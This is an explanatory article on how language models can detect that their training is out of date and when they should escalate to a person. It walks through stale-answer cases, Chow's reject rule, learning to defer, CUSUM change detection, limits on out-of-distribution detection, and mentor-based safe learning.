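# Training AI models to ask for human help when their training is out of date

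## What it means for a model's training to be out of date

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, learns from an enormous body of text and then, for most purposes, stops learning. Its training cutoff is the date after which nothing, or almost nothing, entered that text. People go on using the model for months or years afterwards, while governments change, companies release new products, programmers alter the software that the model works with, and employers change their minds about what they want from it. Developers can connect the model to a search engine or replace it with a newer one, but some part of what it learned will always lag behind events. Researchers therefore want to know whether a model can detect that its training is out of date, and whether developers can train it to ask a person at that point instead of extrapolating, without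 having it ask so often that nobody wants to use it.

The plainest example is a change of officeholder. On 28 May 2025 the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked ChatGPT, in Swedish, who the Pope was. ChatGPT replied that "Pope Francis is the current leader of the Roman Catholic Church", but Francis had died on 21 April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study in which 22 public broadcasters put news questions to four assistants, records the same mistake from Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. Copilot gave the date of Francis's death in the same reply. ChatGPT also named Olaf Scholz as German Chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz took office, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the German broadcaster's own account of the study. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, in which the British fact-checking charity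 put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, found that they still sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure.

These assistants can search the web, and the broadcasters traced some of the errors to old or misread web pages, so outdated training is not the only possible cause. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example from tests of small open models on questions that specified a date. The models included Meta's Llama-2, whose training cutoff the paper took to be September 2022. When asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, Llama-2 named Wolf, who was governor at the cutoff, instead of Shapiro, who was governor in 2024.

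### Four ways of going out of date

In the Pennsylvania case, the state, the office and the question are all familiar, and only the answer has changed. Elbadry and colleagues built their test from facts that change in this way (heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organisations, owners of companies) because public records show when each holder took over and left.

Training also goes out of date when something new appears. A model has no information about a song released after its training cutoff.

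Training can also be out of date because the environment behaves differently. This matters most for agents, which are models that act through other software instead of only writing replies. An agent may have learned that a command deletes the temporary files in a folder, but in a later version of the program the same command may delete everything in the folder. Chatbots can change in this way too. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had several chatbots rate the same items day after day. In the middle of the month, the French company Mistral's chat interface changed, and its ratings changed with it for the rest of the month. A program that relied on the old ratings would have kept running, but with different numbers.

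Finally, what people want may have changed. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) describes a case from occupational health. The researchers asked Llama 3.1, indirectly, whether 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in factory workers called for intervention. European Union rules of February 2024 had made that figure the limit. The model relied on older American standards, with higher and less protective thresholds, and gave no sign of doubt. The limit had changed because legislators decided to tolerate less lead, not because lead had become more poisonous. The example could equally count as a changed fact, since the new limit is in a public document. But many changes in what people want are never written down. For example, a manager who used to want every refund paid at once may now want to see the large ones before they are paid, and may only have told two colleagues over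 lunch.

### Distribution shift and structural breaks

Distribution shift is the usual technical name for any difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it is used in. The term covers two quite different problems, which some notation helps to separate. If x is an input, such as a customer's letter, and y is the right response to it, then the training data follow a joint distribution, p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x), where p(x) describes which inputs occur and p(y | x) describes which response is right for a given input.

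Suppose the letters used to arrive in English and now half of them arrive in Portuguese. The inputs have changed, so p(x) is different, but the right way to handle any particular complaint is the same. If instead the letters stay the same and the manager changes the refund rule, p(y | x) changes, because a letter identical to one from last year may now require a different reply.

Portuguese letters look unlike the training data, so a detector that examines only the input could detect the change. The new refund rule doesn't alter the letters, so evidence of it has to come from elsewhere, such as a search result, an unexpected error message, a date, or a person.

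If a model whose training ended in 2022 is asked about 2024, the year in the question shows that the model's training is out of date. Elbadry and colleagues had to restrict their main test to years after each model's cutoff, since otherwise a detector could have scored well by reading the year in the question. In ordinary use, people seldom give a date when they ask, for example, who the Pope is. A model also can't safely compare today's date with the cutoff it reports for itself. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), Llama-3.3 went on claiming knowledge for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to chance. The study of presidential judgments found that on several days Claude Sonnet 5 gave its cutoff as August 2026 instead of January.

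Some changes are routine and some are not. A structural break is a lasting change in how the world works that makes patterns learned before it unreliable. A new governor is hardly that. Governors come and go at a fairly steady pace, and a forecaster can use the pace. Elbadry and colleagues did so with a formula from survival analysis, which estimates the chance that a fact has changed as

s = 1 − exp[−ρ(t − τ)],

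where ρ is the number of changes per year before the cutoff, τ is the cutoff and t is the date in question. For an office that changed hands every four years, ρ is 0.25, and two years after the cutoff the formula gives about 39%. A law that abolished the office, or removed its term limits, would be a structural break. The old value of ρ would then describe a world that no longer exists, and nothing in the formula would reveal it. For a fact with no recorded change before the cutoff, ρ is zero and so is the estimate, however many years go by.

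Statisticians usually locate such breaks afterwards, using data from before and after. Pęzik and colleagues used one of the statisticians' methods to find where a model's knowledge ends. They put 1,713 questions about news events in order of date, scored a model's answers, and used an algorithm to find the dates at which the average score drops. A model in use is in a worse position than the statisticians because all its training data comes from before the break, and it has no later data until someone or something supplies it.

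### Gaps in knowledge and obsolete beliefs

An obsolete belief here is a stored answer that used to be right, whereas a gap means the model has no stored answer. Both can lead to a false reply, but they look different inside the model.

Models tend to be less confident about facts they don't know. In *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026), models' confidence was close to 1 for facts they knew and mostly near 0 for facts they did not. The unknown facts were most common in a set drawn from September 2025 records, probably because many of them postdated the models' training cutoffs.

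In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched the internal activity of Google's small Gemma 2 models for patterns that separate names the model knows from names it doesn't. They asked for facts about players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong. One pattern was active almost exclusively for unknown names. When the researchers strengthened it, the smaller model declined nearly all of a set of questions, and when they removed it, refusals fell sharply. The pattern was also active more often for the titles of 283 songs released after the training cutoff, although the researchers could not rule out that a few of the titles were in the training data.

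The same experiment suggests why an obsolete belief can pass unnoticed. The model has an opposite pattern for names it knows, and strengthening that pattern led it to make up facts about a nonexistent basketball player, where it had previously declined to answer. Familiarity with a name appears to make the model less likely to decline. "Pope" and "Pennsylvania" are very familiar names, so the model may answer questions about them even when its information is out of date. This is an inference, because Ferrando and colleagues did not test facts that had changed, but measurements of confidence also support it.

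Elbadry and colleagues studied outdated answers about who holds a post. Each answer named someone who had left before the model's training cutoff, and the post had changed hands again since the cutoff. They measured the model's uncertainty by its entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next words and low when it puts nearly all of it on one. A check that flagged answers above the 80th percentile of entropy caught 45% of these stale answers and missed the other 55%. Of all the stale answers, 31% had lower entropy than the median correct answer.

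A model can also give an outdated answer when the change happened before its training cutoff. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) collected cases in which a model names the old head of state, chief executive or coach by default, but names the new one when the prompt steers it towards the right time. In these cases, the training data already included the update. A better prompt can fix this kind of error, so the model doesn't need to ask a person for help.

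### The possible responses

A model facing a question that its training may no longer cover can answer, abstain, look the matter up, ask for clarification or escalate. Abstaining means declining to answer or act, whether or not anyone else takes over. Escalating means handing the decision, or a question about it, to a person before going on. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) pairs ambiguous requests with clarification, missing or outdated knowledge with retrieval or deferral, and unreliable tools with verification or a repeated query.

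A model is right to answer far more often than not, because much of what people ask about, such as the method of long division, does not change. When the subject does change, a model can still answer usefully if it gives the date its answer applies to.

Abstaining prevents a false answer but leaves the user without an answer, so it makes sense when a wrong answer would do harm and no better source is available. Assistants rarely abstain. In the broadcasters' study, they refused 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%). *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) defines abstention more broadly, to include replies that express uncertainty or answer only part of a question.

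Looking things up is the natural remedy for changed facts and new things, but the source may be out of date or the model may misuse it. When asked about bird flu, Copilot relied on a BBC article from 2006 to report that a vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford". It also failed to make proper use of the date of Francis's death, which was already in its reply about the Pope.

A clarifying question settles what the user meant. In the blood-lead case, a model might well have asked which country the workers were in. It would have learned from the reply that European limits applied, but not that those limits had changed. When the environment has changed, cautiously testing a command on a copy to see what it does is often better than asking any question.

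The remaining option is escalation, which is most useful when only a person knows the missing information, as with the refund rule, or when someone else has the right to make the decision. People can be out of date too, so escalation helps only if the person asked is better informed than the model or has the authority to decide.

### Measuring the warning signs, and the two errors

A model needs a trigger to do anything other than answer. In most of the research, this trigger is either a confidence score or a score from a separate detector. Three measures describe how good these scores are.

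A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Lin and colleagues point out that a model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence for every answer is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence doesn't help anyone pick out the wrong answers. Calibration also holds only for the questions on which it was measured, so a model that was calibrated on last year's questions may not be calibrated on this year's.

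In selective prediction, a model answers only some inputs and is judged on its errors among those. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers. If a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions, its coverage is 80%. If 40 of those 800 answers are wrong, its error rate is 5%. A stricter score threshold for answering usually lowers both figures, as long as the score separates good answers from bad.

AUROC measures that separation as the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Elbadry and colleagues report that the turnover formula had an AUROC of 0.709 for facts that had changed at least once before the cutoff. Given one such fact that has changed since the cutoff and one that has not, the formula ranks the changed one higher about 71% of the time. For facts with no earlier change, its AUROC was 0.500. Because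 AUROC does not depend on a threshold, it does not show how many cases will be sent to a person.

Because the score is imperfect, whoever chooses the threshold must accept some mixture of two errors. Silent extrapolation is continuing to apply old patterns, without telling anyone, when the training is obsolete. Needless asking is turning to a person when the training is still good. It is a form of over-abstention, which means declining or escalating cases that the model would have handled correctly. Kirichenko and colleagues measure both kinds of error in their test of abstention. Recall is the share of cases calling for abstention in which the model abstained, and precision is the share of its abstentions that were appropriate. The 20 models they tested, from the GPT-4o generation, generally had high precision but weaker recall, so they erred mostly by answering when they should have abstained.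 Which error is worse depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how much of a person's attention asking would take.

| | The model asks | The model proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Training still valid** | Needless asking: a person spends time on a case that the model would have got right | The ordinary good case: a sound answer, and nobody interrupted |
| **Training obsolete** | A useful request: someone with current knowledge or authority can correct the course | Silent extrapolation: the model applies an old pattern and nobody is warned |

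## The decision rule for asking, and why confidence misleads after a change

Where to set the threshold for asking is an old problem. C. K. Chow worked on it in the 1950s for character recognition, where a machine could reject a doubtful character instead of guessing. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for rejecting an input and relates the error rate to the rejection rate. The same rule applies to a language model that can ask a person, provided the model has a good estimate of how likely it is to be right, which it often lacks after the world changes.

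### The cost of an error and the cost of asking

Let p be the chance that the model's answer is right, L the cost of a wrong answer, and c the cost of asking someone who always knows the right one. If the model answers, it incurs L with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)L. If it asks, the cost is c. Answering is cheaper when (1 − p)L < c, which rearranges to

p > 1 − c/L.

Under Chow's rule, a model should answer when its probability of being right is above a threshold, and ask for help when it is below. Suppose an error carries a loss of 100 and asking carries a loss of 5. The threshold is then 1 − 5/100 = 0.95. A model that is 97% likely to be right has an expected loss of 3 if it answers, so it should answer. At 90% the expected loss is 10, so it should ask. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses, so losses of 1,000 and 50 would give the same result.

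Some errors are worse than others. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied a model that predicts whether the Columbia River is warm enough on a given day to harm salmon. Their main scenario assigns a penalty of 100 to a missed warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to an expert's review. When the model predicts a safe day, the only possible error is a miss, so the model should ask whenever the chance of error is above 1%. When it predicts a warm day, it should ask only if that chance is above 33%.

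The person can also be wrong. If the person errs with probability e, asking costs c + eL, and the rule becomes

p > 1 − e − c/L.

Suppose again that a wrong answer costs 100 and asking costs 5. If the person asked is wrong 10% of the time, the expected cost of asking rises to 15, and the model should ask only when its chance of being right is below 0.85. If the person is wrong 40% of the time, the expected cost rises to 45 and the threshold falls to 0.55. A model with a 60% chance of being right should then answer, because the person is no more accurate and asking adds a cost of 5.

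The value of e has to be estimated from the cases the person will see. Yu and colleagues prove that handing over a set of cases raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate on that set than the model. Because missing a warm day carried such a heavy penalty, their system sent many days for review that the model would have got right, and the model was about 93% accurate on the days sent for review. Simulated reviewers who were right 90% of the time therefore lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while those who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%.

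### Choosing an error rate instead

Often nobody can say how much harm an error would do. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a car's autopilot that must decide when to hand control back to the driver. They propose setting an acceptable error rate instead and letting the model answer as many cases as it can without exceeding it.

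Let g(x) be 1 if the model answers input x and 0 if it abstains. Coverage is the average of g(x), written φ = E[g(x)]. Selective risk is the average error among the inputs that the model answers,

R = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / φ,

where f(x) is the model's answer, y is the right answer, and ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. For the earlier model with 80% coverage and 40 wrong answers in 1,000 questions, R is 0.04/0.8, or 5%. A plot of R against φ for every possible threshold gives the risk-coverage curve, which shows how many answers the model must give up to reach a given error rate.

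Given a trained classifier and a confidence score, Geifman and El-Yaniv's method uses labelled examples to search for a confidence threshold that keeps the selective risk below a target with high probability. On a standard set of small photographs, they set a maximum error rate of 1% and allowed a 0.1% chance that the guarantee would fail. The classifier answered 79% of the test pictures and got 0.92% of those answers wrong.

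The guarantee holds only if the model's future inputs and their correct answers follow the same distribution as the labelled examples. If a manager changes the refund rule the week after someone sets the threshold, the guarantee no longer applies, but the threshold stays the same.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule in its simplest form assigns the same penalty to every request for help. But people are better at some cases than others, and *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposes training a model to take this into account. Its example is a model that detects melanoma but is poor at recognising the unpigmented kind. A confidence threshold would send those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should make the diagnosis despite its low confidence.

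They called the approach learning to defer. In the notation of Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, training looks for a classifier h and a rejector r that together minimise

L(h, r) = E[ℓ(x, y, h(x)) · 1{r(x) = 0} + ℓ_exp(x, y, m) · 1{r(x) = 1}].

Here m is the person's answer, r(x) is 1 when the system hands over the case, and each 1{…} equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The system therefore incurs the classifier's loss on the cases it keeps and the person's loss on the cases it hands over. If the person's loss is a constant c, the objective is the same as in Chow's setting. If both losses count errors, the best policy is to hand over a case whenever the person is at least as likely as the classifier to be right on it.

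The objective is hard to optimise directly because it jumps as cases move between the model and the person. Mozannar and Sontag address this by adding "defer" to the classifier's possible answers. Their training loss rewards the right label on every example, and also "defer" on examples that the person got right. Training the classifier and the deferral rule together also helps when the model is too simple to learn everything, because its limited capacity can go to the cases that the person handles badly.

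All this requires records of people's past decisions and the right answers. After a structural break, training on those records still rewards the old answers, and the rejector has learned where the model used to be weaker than the person. Some newer methods keep learning after deployment. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (2026) describes one that updates its estimates of all the available experts each time it consults one of them, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) covers experts whose accuracy changes, for instance as they tire.

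### When the estimate is obsolete

The rule requires the true probability that an answer is right, but a model has only an estimate. Suppose a model states 0.97 confidence in the name of a governor, but the office has changed hands so often since the training cutoff that such answers are right only 30% of the time. The model estimates that answering has an expected cost of 3, less than the cost of 5 for asking, so it answers. The true expected cost of answering is 70. Asking would have cost 5, or 15 if the person asked errs 10% of the time.

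Raising the threshold would help little. It would have to be above 0.97 for the model to ask in this case, and the model would then also ask about every correct answer it gave with the same confidence. That would be worthwhile if outdated answers tended to have lower confidence than current ones, but Elbadry and colleagues found that measures based on a model's output were close to guessing at identifying changed facts, with an average AUROC of 0.49 to 0.54.

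*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule also fails to give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class of data, which can help when the errors differ between classes, as they might between types of land in a satellite image. But for obsolete beliefs, the useful classes would be "changed" and "unchanged", and the model lacks the information to tell which one a question belongs to.

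Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, works out how much a bad estimate can cost. The setting is a small language model that can hand a task to a larger one partway through its answer, which Shaikh calls Bayesian self-escalation. As the small model writes, the system takes a reading at each step, such as the entropy of the next-word probabilities. Records of earlier attempts show how common each reading is in attempts that succeed and in attempts that fail. Bayes' rule then updates the estimated chance of success:

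new log-odds = old log-odds + log[f₁(z) / f₀(z)],

where z is the reading, f₁(z) is its probability in a successful attempt and f₀(z) its probability in a failed one. Before the last step, the best threshold also depends on the computation still to pay for and on the value of waiting for another reading. At the last step the model should hand over if its estimate is below q − γ/L, where q is the larger model's chance of being right and γ is the cost of the handover. This is the same rule as before, and with a γ of 5 and an L of 100, values of 1, 0.9 and 0.6 for q give thresholds of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.55.

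Shaikh tried a simplified version, with one fixed threshold, on 257 programming tasks. The small model solved 62.3% of them alone. When it could hand tasks to the larger model, it did so for 37% of them, and the pair solved 74.7% of all the tasks while generating about as much text in total as the small model had alone. The larger model also failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the small one had failed.

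When the threshold is set where answering and escalating have the same expected loss, bad estimates add an expected loss of at most L times the average gap between the estimated and true chances of success. In the governor example the gap is 0.67, so the bound is 67, and the actual extra loss is 70 − 5 = 65. The extra loss is close to the bound because the error is large and puts the estimate above the threshold when the true chance is below it. A model that overestimated its chances by the same amount but still asked would have no extra loss.

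When Shaikh gave 30% of the failing attempts in a simulation the same readings as successful ones, accuracy dropped from 95.2% to 85.7%. Escalations fell from 47% of cases to 37%, even though the model needed more help. Outdated beliefs should have much the same effect, although Shaikh did not test this. Real agents also have trouble judging their own progress. Lin and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the current step number.

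### Unfamiliar questions

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) studied a related failure in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. They trained a model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested it with questions from five other collections mixed in, including news articles and trivia. When the model's confidence was 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on the familiar questions but only about 45% of the time on the unfamiliar ones. No single threshold could suit both groups, and the model answered too many of the unfamiliar questions.

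Abstaining on everything unfamiliar would have been too cautious, since the model got 40% to 48% of the questions right in four of the five other collections. Kamath and colleagues instead trained a second, simple classifier to predict when the model would be wrong, using the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. They trained it on the Wikipedia questions and one of the other collections, then tested it on a collection left out of its training. The share of questions the system could answer at 80% accuracy rose from 48.2% to 56.1%. Perfect prediction of the model's errors would have raised it to 74.9%.

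Part of the improvement depended on clues that a changed fact doesn't provide. One was passage length, which differs a good deal from one collection to another, and coverage fell to 51.7% without it. Length wouldn't reveal that an election had changed who governs Pennsylvania, because the question is the same length before and after.

Image models have similar trouble with unfamiliar inputs. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) added simulated cloud and other disturbances to satellite pictures. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy was 15%, yet the models were confident enough to answer in almost every case. Recalibration alone may not fix this. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports that temperature scaling, a common way of correcting overconfidence, made the stated probabilities more accurate but didn't make abstention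 work much better. Temperature scaling rescales a model's scores, so it does little to rank wrong answers below right ones.

In all these tests the inputs changed while the right answers stayed the same. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) compared the effects of missing data and the passage of time on a program that predicts how people will rate films. It measured confidence by the number of ratings the program had already seen for the person or the film. When the people were new to the program, abstaining on the least certain quarter of predictions reduced the typical error from 1.057 to 1.012 stars. When the program learned from early ratings and predicted later ones, abstaining on the least certain 10% reduced the error from 1.027 to 1.021, but abstaining on 25% raised it to 1.035, which was worse than answering everything.

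A large number of old ratings means the program could once predict a person's taste well, but it doesn't indicate whether that taste has changed. The same is probably true of a language model and a name that appears often in its training data. Doku found a better signal in the disagreement among five copies of the program that started training from different random settings. When the program abstained on the cases where the copies disagreed most, the error on later ratings fell from 1.024 to 1.001. But all five copies had learned from the same old data, so they could still give the same outdated answer.

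### A gate for unfamiliar inputs

In their river study, Yu and colleagues tested a more direct approach, checking whether an input resembles the training data and calling in an expert if it doesn't. They trained a model on weather and river-flow records up to 2010, then kept it fixed and tested different ways of deciding which of its predictions an expert should review.

On later data from the same place, Chow's rule had the lowest loss, at 0.416 per day, where a single review counts as 1. A more elaborate system that combined six kinds of warning sign had a loss of 0.567, although it was slightly better at ranking the model's errors (an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.869). It estimated risks poorly near the 1% threshold, where most of the high-loss decisions lay, and asked for review on 44% of days, against 31% for Chow's rule.

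The elaborate system also had a gate that computed the Mahalanobis distance for each day. This measures how far a set of readings is from the training average, taking into account how much the readings normally vary and move together. If a day was further out than 95% of the training days, the gate set the chance of error to at least one half. Even when the possible error was a false alarm, the expected loss was then at least 1.5, more than the loss assigned to a review, so the system sent the day to the expert.

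Yu and colleagues then moved the model to ten other river stations, where it was wrong on 33.6% to 82.8% of days. Chow's rule sent only 8.2% to 35.6% of days for review, because the model was still confident. The gate sent all days for review at every station. With a perfect reviewer, its penalty was exactly 1 per day, the lowest of any method at eight of the ten stations.

At that point, though, the expert was making all the decisions. When Yu and colleagues limited reviews to half the days and assumed a reviewer who was right 95% of the time, the gated system had a loss of 1.773 per day, compared with 1.778 for Chow's rule. The gate had detected that the rivers were unfamiliar, but it helped little in choosing which days to review.

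Yu and colleagues also say that the gate misses changes in the right answer that leave the inputs looking the same. Suppose biologists decided that salmon start to suffer at 16°C instead of 18°C. The weather and flow readings at the original station would look the same as before, so the gate would let them through, and the model would keep calling days safe by the old standard. In the notation used earlier, the gate monitors p(x), but an obsolete belief is a problem with p(y | x).

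### How rare changes are

Even a detector that did pick up changed answers would raise mostly false alarms if few cases followed a structural break. Suppose 1% of a model's cases follow a break, and the detector catches 90% of them while raising a false alarm on 10% of the rest. That is good performance, roughly equivalent to an AUROC of 0.9 or more. In 10,000 cases, 100 follow a break and the detector catches 90 of them. It also raises 990 false alarms among the other 9,900. The model therefore asks for help 1,080 times, and only about 8% of those requests are warranted.

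For half the requests to be warranted, the detector could raise only 90 false alarms in 9,900 cases, or about 0.9%. It would have to cut its false alarms by more than 90% while still catching as many real changes.

Whether 8% is good enough depends on who answers the requests. Suppose the model is right 30% of the time on the obsolete cases and 97% of the time on the others, with the same costs of 100 for an error and 5 for asking. If the model answered all 1,080 cases itself, the expected cost would be 90 × 70 + 990 × 3 = 9,270. Sending them to a person who is always right would cost 5,400, so the detector would be worth using despite the false alarms. Sending them to a person who errs 10% of the time would cost 16,200, which is worse than having no detector. If there were only 90 false alarms, asking that same person would cost 2,700, compared with 6,570 if the model answered those cases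 itself.

The same detector makes a larger share of warranted requests where changes are more common. If 10% of cases follow a break, half of its requests are warranted. It therefore makes sense to use a detector first on subjects known to change often, such as who holds an office, and more sparingly elsewhere.

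## What can be proved about noticing a change and asking for help

Detecting a change is easier with evidence from many cases. A company can learn little from one complaint about a refund, but if it gets thirty in a day after years of two or three a day, it has reason to think something has changed. Statisticians have proved how fast the best methods can detect such a shift as it happens, a problem they call quickest change detection.

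### Adding up the evidence

The standard method is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial inspection. It needs a description of how observations behave before the change, f, and after it, g. For each new observation x, the test computes log[g(x)/f(x)], which is positive if x is more probable after the change and negative if it is more probable before. It adds the result to a running total and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative:

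Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + log[g(xₙ)/f(xₙ)]).

The test raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h. The reset matters because a change can come at any time. Without the reset, a long quiet period would push the total far below zero, and the evidence after a change would first have to bring the total back up to zero.

Suppose a measurement follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and its mean moves from 0 to 1. Each reading x then adds x − 1/2 to the total, so a reading of 1.6 adds 1.1 and a reading of 0.2 subtracts 0.3. The average step is −1/2 before the change, so the total keeps returning to zero, but it becomes +1/2 once the mean moves, and the total climbs.

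*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes two measures of such a test: the average number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the expected delay in detecting a change. In his 1971 theory, Lorden set a minimum for the average time to a false alarm and sought the shortest worst-case delay. A threshold of h guarantees an average of at least eʰ observations between false alarms, so a threshold of 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 1,000) gives at least 1,000. After the change, the total climbs by half a unit per observation, so it takes about 6.9/0.5, or 14, observations to reach the threshold.

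According to *Robust Quickest Change Detection in Multi-Stream Non-Stationary Processes* (2024), CUSUM is optimal by this worst-case standard. No other test could therefore shorten the worst-case delay without raising more false alarms.

Reducing false alarms adds little delay if the change is large. A threshold of 9.2 gives at least 10,000 observations between false alarms and increases the delay to only about 18 observations. Small changes take much longer to detect. If the mean moves by a tenth of a standard deviation, the average step after the change is only 0.005, and the test needs more than 1,000 observations to reach even the lower threshold.

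### Why one conversation is too short

Suppose that people correct 2% of a refund chatbot's answers while its information is current, and 10% after the company changes its rules. Each correction adds ln(0.10/0.02), or 1.61, to the total, and each uncorrected answer subtracts about 0.09. Even if a user corrected every answer, it would take five corrections to reach a threshold of 6.9. If people corrected 10% of answers, the alarm would come after about 80 answers.

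Few conversations contain 80 answers about refunds, but a monitor that pools a thousand such answers a day would raise the alarm in about two hours. Even with a threshold of 12.8, which allows at most about one false alarm a year at that volume, it would raise the alarm within four hours. The company that runs the chatbot is therefore much better placed to use this kind of test than the model is.

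The monitor still needs people to supply the corrections, and its designer has to guess what a change will look like. If the monitor is designed for a correction rate of 10% but the new rules raise the rate only to 3%, the average step will still be negative. The total will then keep returning to zero, and the monitor will hardly ever detect the change.

### Recognising an unfamiliar input

Within a single conversation, a model can try to judge whether the input is unfamiliar, as the gate in the river study did. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. It is difficult because the detector learns only from familiar examples but must recognise kinds of input it has never seen.

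In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended their 2022 work on when an algorithm can learn to detect data unlike its training examples. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as desired to the lowest achievable error. The same algorithm must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data in a specified set.

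One proof shows that no algorithm can reliably detect unfamiliar inputs across every possible combination of familiar and unfamiliar data. One obstacle is overlap, where the same input could come from either kind of data. Even without overlap, detection with ordinary fully connected neural networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Any finite set of training examples leaves gaps, and the examples don't show whether the inputs in a gap are familiar.

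Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable under narrower assumptions, as when images clearly differ from the training images in both subject and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, found that a detector can learn to flag unfamiliar inputs if every one of them is more than a distance τ from all the familiar ones. The detector accepts anything within τ of a training example and flags the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and with more examples it flags fewer familiar ones by mistake. The number of examples it needs depends on the data, unless there is a limit to how widely the familiar inputs spread. Without this minimum distance, detection is still learnable if the probability of inputs varies smoothly enough from place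 to place.

None of this helps when the refund rule changes but the letters don't. Any score computed from a letter alone then has an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

### Asking a mentor

An agent that can't work out the right action from the input can ask someone. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies when occasional questions are enough to keep an agent from doing irreparable harm. Most theories of learning by experience assume that an agent can try everything and make up for its mistakes later, which is an unsuitable assumption for a surgical robot.

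In their model, an agent goes through T steps. At each step it receives an input xₜ and either chooses an action yₜ or asks a mentor, who replies with the action that the mentor would take. The payoff μₜ(xₜ, yₜ) is the chance of getting through that step without a catastrophe, if none has happened before. The chance of getting through all the steps is the product of the payoffs:

μ₁(x₁, y₁) × μ₂(x₂, y₂) × … × μ_T(x_T, y_T).

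Small risks therefore accumulate. An agent with a payoff of 0.999 at every step has only about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. It needs about 0.99999 at every step for a 99% chance.

The agent never observes the payoffs, because people usually find out whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's replies. Its regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. Plaut and colleagues want both the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to fall to zero as T grows. The second requirement rules out the trivial solution of always asking.

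The mentor need not be perfect, but low regret is little assurance of safety if the mentor is dangerous. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

To ask less often, the agent has to apply what it learned from one input to others. Local generalization is the assumption that it can do this between similar inputs. If π(x) is the mentor's action for input x, then for some constant L,

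|μₜ(x, π(x)) − μₜ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two inputs. In words, if x′ is close to x, then using the mentor's action for x′ at x is almost as safe as using the mentor's action for x.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good description of the inputs would place the two spots far apart. The agent needs a reliable measure of how far a new input is from the nearest relevant one it has asked about, but it doesn't need to know L or have the description itself.

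### Why rare questions can fail

Plaut and colleagues prove a discouraging general result, even assuming local generalization. If an agent's rate of asking for help falls to zero, then for a long enough run there is some environment in which its regret is close to 1. In that environment, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor is certain to avoid. This holds even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows all of them in advance.

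The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into f equal sections and gives the agent two actions. In each section, a coin toss decides which action is safe, and the other carries a small risk that rises from zero at the edges of the section to L/(2f) in the middle. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the safe action can switch from one section to the next without violating local generalization. The agent therefore learns nothing about other sections from a reply about one, and has to guess in any section it hasn't asked about.

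Suppose L is 1 and the agent asks 100 questions in a million steps. With 10,000 sections, it has no information about at least 9,900, so it takes the risky action on about 495,000 steps. The average risk on each is 1 in 40,000. The chance of getting through them all is about e^(−12.4), or four in a million.

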